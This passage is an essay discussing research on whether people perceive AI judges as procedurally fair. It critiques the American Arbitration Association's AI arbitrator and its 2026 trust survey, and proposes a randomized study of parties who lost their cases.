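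In experiments published in 2022 by the legal scholars Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia, people read about imaginary cases and rated the procedure as fairer when the judge was human than when it was an AI. The gap shrank when the AI's decision was easy to understand and the parties had a hearing, and an AI judge with both could seem about as fair as a human judge with neither. Designers can therefore supply part of what people find missing in an AI judge. By this standard, the association was wise to let the parties correct the AI's summaries, which gives them some assurance that it has taken account of what they submitted. But withholding the AI's analysis weakens that assurance, and a documents-only case has no hearing.

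The American Arbitration Association acknowledges in its June 2026 essay *The AAA® AI Arbitrator* that "A faster process is not better if parties do not trust it." In September it reported, in *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026), that arbitration professionals who regularly use AI trust it considerably more than those who don't. The title suggests that experience creates the trust, but it could as easily be that people who already trust AI choose to use it. The finding also covers professionals, not the parties who can lose money in a dispute.

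Tyler's method would give better evidence. The association could ask parties who had just lost whether the procedure was fair and whether they would use it again. Because both sides have to opt in, the AI arbitrator's users are probably more trusting than most people, so the comparison would need parties who agreed to have the award drafted by either an AI or a person, chosen at random.
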